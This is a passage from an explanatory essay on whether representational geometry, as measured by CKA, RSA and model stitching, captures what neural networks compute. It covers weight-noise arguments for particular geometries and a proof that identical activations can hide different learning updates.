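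Shkolnikov suggests that this is partly because the readouts had to predict only five numbers from 1,024 activations, which many different arrangements allow. His test was also not very sensitive. The eight models all explained between 0.48 and 0.56 of the variation, so there were only small differences in accuracy for CKA to predict, and the 28 pairs aren't independent because each model appears in seven of them. Two readouts can also be equally accurate but make mistakes on different photographs. So the result shows that CKA poorly predicts which models will perform about equally well on this task, but it doesn't show that geometry makes no difference to how they do it.

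*Model stitching* tests function more directly. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer and check whether the combined network still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on images that the first network represents the same way as the ordinary test images, and found that the two methods could disagree considerably.

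### The same geometry with different functions

Function can also change while the geometry stays the same. Suppose a language model reads film reviews and has to answer "good" or "bad" in one task, and "yes" or "no" in another. If the text before the answer is identical, the activations are too, and RSA and CKA both give a perfect similarity score.

The two tasks would still change the model differently during training. Each possible answer has its own weights in the model's last layer. As in O'Brien and Opie's colour network, each training step changes those weights by a positive or negative multiple of the activation, depending on the error for that answer.

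Suppose the activation is (1, 2), the correct answer is "good", and the model gives each of the two permitted answers a probability of ½. The error is −½ for "good" and ½ for "bad", so training moves the weights for "good" towards (1, 2) and those for "bad" away from it. The other task changes only the weights for "yes" and "no", so the two updates have no weights in common and are at right angles.

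Sweeney (2026) proved this in general in *The Geometry of Updates*. If two tasks produce the same activations, any measure that uses only activations must give them the same score as a task compared with itself, even if the two tasks change the last layer in unrelated ways. In an experiment where only the answer words differed, comparing activations identified the best task to prepare a model for another 20% of the time, no better than chance. Sweeney's measure, which also uses the errors, identified the best task 66.7% of the time.

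The proof concerns only the last layer, and Sweeney doesn't claim that CKA is always uninformative. When the tasks used naturally different texts, activation-based measures did about as well as his. But his result makes it hard to treat geometry as a full account of function. If the second task had been to say whether each review was long, the activations would still have been identical, but the model would have had to learn to use different information from them.

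### Why some geometries may be more likely

The elephants show that one function is compatible with many geometries, but ordinary training may not produce them all equally often. Kriegeskorte and Kievit suggest that giving similar items nearby patterns helps with generalisation, because later regions can easily group the items and ignore their differences.

Braun and colleagues found that in linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noise in the inputs requires an orderly hidden layer. Noise in the weights does favour particular geometries. In the simplest case, a network has to turn an input of 1 into an output of 1, using one hidden unit. The first weight can be any number *q* other than zero, as long as the second is 1/*q*. Noise in the input has the same effect for every *q*, because the two weights always multiply to 1. But if both weights vary randomly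 with a small variance *σ*², the variance of the output is about

*q*²*σ*² + *σ*²/*q*²

This is 2*σ*² when *q* is 1 and about 9.1*σ*² when *q* is 3. Large hidden activations amplify errors in the second weight, and a large second weight amplifies errors in the first weight.

In a bigger network, noise in the weights restricts the hidden patterns to a single possible similarity matrix for a given task and set of inputs. Single units can still respond differently from one network to another, because rotating the patterns doesn't change the matrix. In the hierarchy task, items that were closer in the hierarchy had more similar patterns. The digit-recognising networks behaved comparably. Versions with rescaled, duplicated or idle hidden units classified the images just as well at first, but lost accuracy faster than the originals as Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights.

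This is the best defence of geometry as a level of explanation, because connections in the brain are noisy too, and training methods that keep weights small may favour the same solutions. It could also help explain *representational drift*, in which neurons' responses to the same stimulus change over time while perception and behaviour stay stable. If the drift only rotates the patterns, a measure such as RSA would capture what stays the same.

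Braun and colleagues' result also gives Kieval a reason to expect systems with the same task to have similar geometries, but only if they are under this kind of pressure to be efficient. The geometry depends on what the networks minimise. Networks with the smallest possible weights had a similarity matrix that mixed the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs, so it differed from the matrix of networks that minimised hidden activity along with the second table of weights. Two efficient networks that compute the same function can therefore have an RSA score below 1.

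The distances between patterns explain why a later neuron can separate one branch of the hierarchy from another, but they don't explain why the patterns have those distances, even when the task fixes the geometry completely. To explain that, Braun and colleagues had to refer to the training data, which included the correct position of every item in the hierarchy.
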